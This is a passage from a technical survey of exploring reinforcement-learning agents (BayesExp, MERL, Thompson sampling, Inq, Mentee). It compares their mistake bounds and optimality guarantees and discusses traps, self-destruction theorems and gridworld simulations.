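
Two changes to the example make the number of mistakes depend on the discount. First, each choice commits the agent to its outcome for about 1/(1−γ) steps. A smaller difference in the odds is then enough to lower the value by ε, and detecting it takes more pulls, which multiplies the number of mistakes by 1/(1−γ)². Second, *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) adds a wait of about 1/(1−γ) steps before each choice, and only the agent's last action counts. If the agent is going to choose wrongly, its value is already too low during the wait, so a single wrong choice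 produces about 1/(1−γ) mistakes.

The resulting lower bound is proportional to

K / (ε²(1−γ)³) × log(K/δ).

The upper bound grows in the same way as the lower bound except for one extra factor, log(1/(ε(1−γ))), which comes from the length of the bursts and is 4.6 in the example. The constants in the two bounds differ by much more than this factor. The theorem does not specify the constant in the lower bound. If that constant were 1, the lower bound would be about 3.5 million in the example, and the upper bound would be almost 8,000 times as high.

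The lower bound concerns one difficult kind of list, and Lattimore and Hutter do not claim that their algorithm is close to the best possible on others. Suppose the environments are Markov decision processes with 20 states and two actions, and each of the 40 state-action pairs has two possible rules for what happens next. The list then has 2^40 environments, about a trillion, and the bound for BayesExp grows in proportion to that number. An algorithm designed for such processes can learn about each pair separately. The 2012 paper proves a bound for one such algorithm that is proportional to the number of pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors, provided that each pair leads to at most two possible next states.

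Sunehag and Hutter note that growth in proportion to the number of environments is unavoidable in general. They avoid it for some classes by building environments from partial descriptions, which they call laws. In the example just given, 80 laws generate all 2^40 environments. For deterministic environments, they prove error bounds that grow with the number of laws. The 2014 algorithm does not use such structure and treats its K environments as separate hypotheses.

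### Easier environments

The 2014 algorithm can do far better than its general bound when environments are easy to tell apart. Lattimore and Hutter show this for γ = 0, where only the next reward matters, with K levers that pay 1 or 0. In environment k, lever k pays with probability 1/2, and every other lever pays with a probability that is lower by a gap Δ_k, which is at least ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes is at most the sum of

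(4/Δ_k²) × log(K/δ²)

over all the environments except the true one. For ten levers, gaps of 0.4 and the same ε and δ as before, this comes to about 1,900. The general bound gives about 4 million.

Most of this difference is due to failure phases. They account for all but 155,000 of the 4 million, and they cannot occur at γ = 0, because a coming burst does not affect the value of the current step. The rest comes mainly from the counters, which grow with the actual distance, while the general proof assumes that a burst adds only the minimum, here 0.000625. Once the agent is fairly sure which lever is best, pulling a wrong lever k adds about 0.16 to the counter of environment k, so about sixty pulls eliminate that environment.

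Sixty pulls are still far more than a Bayesian agent needs. They typically reduce the wrong environment's weight to less than one billionth of the true one's, and B would have stopped trying the lever long before. A guarantee that holds for every environment on the list requires these extra pulls, because the agent cannot rely on its own beliefs to decide when to stop testing.

### Comparison with MERL

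*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) had already bounded the number of mistakes for finite classes, but only for deterministic environments, where one wrong prediction rules an environment out. Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), which preceded BayesExp, was Lattimore and colleagues' first algorithm to give a finite bound for random environments as well.

MERL looks for the two remaining environments in which the value of some policy differs most. It again considers only policies that are optimal in a remaining environment, but it does not use a mixture. If the difference exceeds ε/4, it follows the policy for a fixed number of steps and compares the reward it collects with the two predictions. It eliminates an environment once the accumulated error is too large to be due to chance. When the largest difference is small enough, it follows the optimal policy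 of the first remaining environment on its list.

Each burst in MERL thus tests only two environments, using only their rewards. Suppose a light is usually red in one environment and usually green in another, and the colour indicates which of two doors leads to a reward. A MERL agent ignores the light and has to try the doors. In the 2014 algorithm, the light changes the weights in the mixture and counts towards eliminating the wrong environment. In that algorithm, each burst also updates the counters of all the environments at once.

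MERL's bound contains the square of a logarithm and much larger constants. For the running example, it is about 4 × 10^15 mistakes, more than 100,000 times the figure for the 2014 algorithm. Both figures are upper bounds, so they do not show how much the algorithms' numbers of mistakes would differ in practice. The 2014 algorithm also has the advantages of a simpler proof and the adaptive result for levers.

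A modified MERL covers some infinite classes. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference between a policy's values in them, over all policies and histories. If finitely many groups of environments, each within a small distance ε, cover the class, the modified MERL can test the groups instead of the individual environments. Its bound then depends on the number of groups, and it guarantees an accuracy of 2ε instead of ε.

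The class of all computable environments has no such cover, and Lattimore and colleagues state that no algorithm has a finite sample-complexity bound that holds across the class. Extending the 2014 algorithm to AIXI's class would therefore require a weaker guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter expect that the algorithm can be extended to countable classes, with asymptotic bounds that depend on the true environment.

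## Traps, other exploring agents and simulations

### What the guarantees leave out

None of the guarantees so far measures the reward an agent loses by entering a trap. Leike illustrates this with an example from Hutter in which an agent chooses between two doors. One leads to heaven, with reward 1 forever, and the other to hell, with reward 0 forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. If it picks hell, nothing it does afterwards makes any difference, so its gap is zero and it counts as optimal. But its regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy from the start, grows by 1 at every step. No agent can keep regret low in both versions of this environment.

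That agent was just unlucky. In other environments, an agent could stay safe by trying nothing new, but then it would not be asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never tried it.

The 2013 agent would eventually jump. Suppose staying on the ground gives a reward of 1/2 forever, and the agent considers two environments. In the first, which has weight 0.01, jumping gives 1 forever. In the second, it gives 0 forever. The Bayes-optimal policy B stays on the ground, because jumping is worth only 0.01. But a jump would reveal which environment is the true one, so its expected information gain is the full entropy of the agent's beliefs, 0.081 bits. With thresholds ε_t = 1/√t, the agent jumps at step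 154. If the first environment had a weight of one in a million, the agent would jump after about 2.2 billion steps. The 2014 algorithm, which gives both environments an initial weight of 1/2, jumps at the first step.

### Destruction or incapacitation

Cohen and colleagues prove that every asymptotically optimal agent has this problem. Their theorem covers any event that an agent could cause, such as its own destruction. They call an event accessible infinitely often if a situation that a program can recognise from the history keeps recurring, and each time, following a fixed computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least a fixed positive probability.

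The theorem assumes that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all environments with computable probabilities, and that the true environment has no heaven, meaning that the agent's value does not approach 1. With probability 1, the event then either happens or stops being accessible infinitely often. So the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined, since the theorem holds for any definition. How well the word "incapacitated" fits depends on the case. A chess program that cannot destroy itself lacks nothing, but a person or an autopilot in that position would have lost a great deal of control.

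BayesExp is only weakly optimal. By a second theorem, the same conclusion holds for weakly optimal agents if the dangerous situations recur at a positive fraction of all steps. If the cliff is there only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the theorem does not imply that such an agent will go over it.

The proof uses the same kind of environment in which AIXI fails. Suppose an agent tries some course of action only n times. There is a computable environment that behaves like the true one until the next try, and then gives reward 1 forever. The agent's history is the same in both, so it never discovers this reward, and its value stays below the optimal value of 1 by some margin. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has less than a 1% chance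 of surviving 500 tries, and no chance of surviving infinitely many.

The theorem gives no time limit, and as the one-in-a-million jump shows, the 2013 agent may take billions of steps before it encounters a particular danger. But the theorem does affect how we judge AIXI's failure. Cohen and colleagues point out that AIXI may stop exploring because it judges the risk too high, and they consider this reasonable.

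### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which at each step either follows B or lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action. Mentee has beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy, and it is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more about them by doing so.

Suppose that both priors have finite entropy and give positive weight to the truth, and that the effective horizon H_t(ε) is bounded over time for each ε. Then the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to zero, and in the limit Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's. The mentor does not have to be good at the task, but should know to avoid fatal actions such as jumping off a cliff.

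This makes only the exploration safe. Mentee can still walk into a trap while following B if its beliefs are wrong. It may also never discover a reward that the mentor never looks for. For fully observable environments with finitely many states, Cohen and colleagues cite Kosoy's stronger result that an agent has finite regret if its mentor always has some chance of picking the best action. That agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there, so this approach doesn't help in environments where states never recur.

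### The case for asymptotic optimality

Leike knew of the trap problem and still concluded that asymptotic optimality is the only criterion for general reinforcement learning that is both objective and non-trivial. Every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another. Bayes-optimality depends on the prior, and the dogmatic prior makes almost any policy Bayes-optimal. The example of the two doors rules out low regret as a criterion. Asymptotic optimality is objective because its definition does not mention a prior, and non-trivial because some agents achieve it and AIXI does not.

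Leike also points out that no finite stretch of time affects whether an agent satisfies the criterion, so an agent could do nothing useful for a billion steps and still satisfy it. He leaves open what a good criterion would be. Mentee's guarantee, which came four years later, also holds for any prior that meets the conditions, so Leike's claim now seems right only for agents that have to learn without help.

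Traps matter less if the agent can always recover. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that follows even the worst policy up to step t, and then switches to the best one, loses an amount of value that goes to zero as t grows. In such environments, the average regret per step of an agent that is optimal in mean goes to zero if the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the horizon grows more slowly than t. Recoverability is a strong requirement with geometric discounting, because the horizon does not grow and recovery has to become faster and faster. This result assumes optimality in mean, so it does not directly apply to BayesExp.

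### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling draws an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the optimal policy for that environment for H_t(ε_t) steps, and then draws again. It has no separate trigger for exploration and explores whenever it draws an environment whose optimal policy is not optimal in μ. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* proves that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean in any countable class that contains μ, without any condition on the discount. The result therefore holds even for the discount weights 1/k², for which no deterministic agent is weakly optimal over all computable environments.

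Intuitively, the agent recovers from bad draws. If it draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it follows the policy for that environment, earns less than predicted, and lowers that environment's weight. The agent may learn nothing from following the policy for an environment that predicts too little reward, but it will also keep drawing better environments, since the weight of the true environment μ does not go to zero.

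Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. Suppose staying gives a reward of 1/2, and a path that takes two steps to walk may have opened. The agent keeps sampling environments in which the path is open. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but it has committed to the second. With a discount of 0.99, this commitment lowers its value by only about 0.005, but the loss occurs infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues call Thompson sampling weakly optimal in both papers and cite the 2016 paper, which leaves open whether it is.

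Thompson sampling follows only policies that are optimal in some environment, so it would never give up reward to read the map in the earlier example. In *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues describe a problem in which the most efficient way to learn is to take actions that the agent already knows to be poor. Thompson sampling and optimistic agents avoid such actions, while the 2013 agent takes them if they are informative, even when they cannot lead to more reward.

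An example adapted from the 2016 paper shows that the difference can be large. There are 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.995, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. B pulls the first lever forever and gets 0.005 less per step than it could. Thompson sampling picks one of the other hundred at random and pulls it for a whole horizon before it draws again. With a horizon of 299 steps, it goes about 15,000 steps on average without reward before it finds the right lever. The 2013 agent can test all the levers in a single burst of 299 steps.

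### Inq

No deterministic agent can be strongly optimal over all computable environments, but it was long unknown whether a randomised one could be. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) showed that one can, using an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). Like the 2013 agent, Inq explores to gain information, but it decides at random at every step whether to explore.

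For every length m, Inq considers the m-step expedition with the highest expected information gain. It considers expeditions that start now and also those that it could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

min(1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected gain at the expedition's start),

where η is a constant, and otherwise takes B's action. The first term ensures that the probabilities never add up to more than 1.

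BayesExp always finishes a burst of exploration, whereas Inq has to choose an expedition again at every step to complete it. For a five-step expedition, the probability of choosing it is at most 1/150 at each step. If nothing else leads Inq to take the same actions, its chance of completing all five steps is at most one in 76 billion.

Inq's lack of commitment makes it strongly optimal. Inq again has only a finite amount to learn, so its total probability of exploring goes to zero. It then almost always does what B does, and B's value approaches the best possible, as it does between the bursts of the 2013 agent. The value of BayesExp, by contrast, can drop each time a burst begins.

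The proof needs a bounded horizon, which geometric discounting provides. Inq's predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps ahead, but a growing horizon might extend beyond the steps it can predict accurately. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal over all computable environments.

### Optimistic agents

An optimistic agent follows the policy with the highest value in any environment it has not yet ruled out. This makes it explore, because an environment in which it expects too much reward soon conflicts with what it observes. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a simpler strategy that is weakly optimal in a restricted set of environments.

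Optimism can fail in an infinite class, such as the earlier one in which "leave" may start to give a reward of 1 at any step k. After a failed try at step 10, leaving would still give a reward of 1 in the environment with k = 11. An optimistic agent will therefore keep leaving forever, although it never gets a reward for leaving in μ. BayesExp avoids this because it takes the weights into account.

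The table compares the agents. All the guarantees require the true environment to be in the agent's class, and Mentee's also requires the mentor's policy to be among the policies Mentee considers.

| Agent | What makes it explore | Guarantee | Further conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BayesExp, 2013 | Expected information gain above ε_t | Weakly optimal | H_t(ε_t)/ε_t grows more slowly than t; horizon never shrinks; finite-entropy prior |
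| BayesExp, 2014 | Disagreement between an environment and the mixture | Finite bound on mistakes | Finite list of environments |
| Thompson sampling | Random draw of an environment | Optimal in mean | Countable class |
| Inq | Chance, which rises with expected information gain | Strongly optimal | Bounded horizon; finite-entropy prior |
| Optimistic agents | The highest promise among remaining environments | Weakly optimal | Restricted classes |
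| Mentee | Chance, which rises with what it expects to learn by deferring | At least the mentor's value in the limit | Bounded horizon; finite-entropy priors |

### Computability

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable deterministic agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple change extends the proof to randomised agents in the case of strong optimality. The next best option is a limit-computable agent. A program can repeatedly guess each action of such an agent, and its guesses eventually stop changing, although we may never know that they have. Leike argues that any ideal agent should be at least limit-computable, because otherwise an ordinary computer cannot even approximate it.

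Ties prevent AIXI from meeting it. If two actions have exactly the same value, increasingly accurate estimates may keep switching which one ranks higher, so the guesses never settle. A program that accepts any action within a small margin of the best can avoid this.

The 2013 agent uses B and has the same difficulty. Leike expects that it is not limit computable, but has no proof, so he modifies it. At step t, he replaces B with a policy whose value under the mixture is within 2^(−t) of the best, and the information-seeking policy with one whose expected gain is within ε_t/2 of the largest. The modified agent is limit computable, and it is weakly optimal in all computable environments if the thresholds are computable and satisfy the usual condition that H_t(ε_t)/(ε_t t) goes to zero.

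The original proof needs few changes. The margin 2^(−t) vanishes, so the agent still does well between bursts. Each burst still has an expected gain of more than ε_t/2, so the bound on the number of bursts at most doubles. The theorem puts no bound on how long the guesses take to settle, so it does not provide a practical algorithm.

### Simulations

Experimenters replace the class of all computable environments with a small class, and exact planning with a search. *AIXIjs* does this in gridworlds, which are mazes of square cells. One cell contains a dispenser that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the agent is there. The planner, ρUCT, samples possible futures at random and favors the actions that led to high rewards in them.

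Its experiments test several ingredients of BayesExp. In a gridworld with a source of noise, agents that sought entropy stayed with the noise, while an information-seeking agent explored normally. In another maze, an information-seeking agent visited every reachable cell within 200 steps. A Bayesian agent whose model allowed only one dispenser could stop looking once it had found the dispenser, while an agent whose model treated every cell separately kept exploring and earned less reward. BayesExp should also be sensitive to the choice of model class, since the model determines how much there is left to learn.

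Cohen and colleagues used the same software in 2019 to compare Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, following the conventions of a 2017 survey by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter. They used a discount of 0.99, 600 sampled futures per decision and a planning horizon of six steps, and they report averages over 50 runs as curves rather than scores. The three agents did about equally well in grids of 10 by 10 cells. In grids of 20 by 20, Inq and BayesExp were still about equal, and both beat Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling probably did worse because it often drew an environment whose dispenser was more than six steps away. Its planner then found no reward within the horizon, so the agent moved at random, whereas Inq and BayesExp always had an incentive to visit new cells.

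So Thompson sampling may have lost because of the planner, which searches only six steps ahead and cannot detect anything that takes longer to learn. With a discount of 0.99, 94% of the discount weight lies beyond those six steps, and crossing the larger grid from corner to corner takes 38 moves. In theory, Thompson sampling follows a policy that walks all the way to the dispenser, and BayesExp computes the largest information gain over a full effective horizon, which is 299 steps at a threshold of 0.05. Sampling adds further errors, since four directions already allow 4,096 sequences of six moves. In *AIXIjs*, even an agent that knew the true environment failed to find the dispenser with very few samples. The simulations therefore show that information gain is a useful guide for exploring a small maze, but they do not test the theorems. Cohen and colleagues also remark that exploring well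 in a gridworld just means visiting new cells.

In the 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues again used a 10-by-10 grid, but made each cell a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step forever. The agents initially believed that each cell was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. The planner again looked six steps ahead, now with 1,200 samples. Mentee's mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps.

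Mentee had help that the other agents lacked, so its win over them is not surprising. Its win over its mentor is more informative, since it must have learned to return to the dispensers. The comparison leaves out the plain Bayes-optimal agent. Given the starting beliefs, entering an unknown cell has an expected reward of at most about −7 per step, so with exact planning that agent would stay where it was and receive zero reward, which is far better than BayesExp did in this maze.
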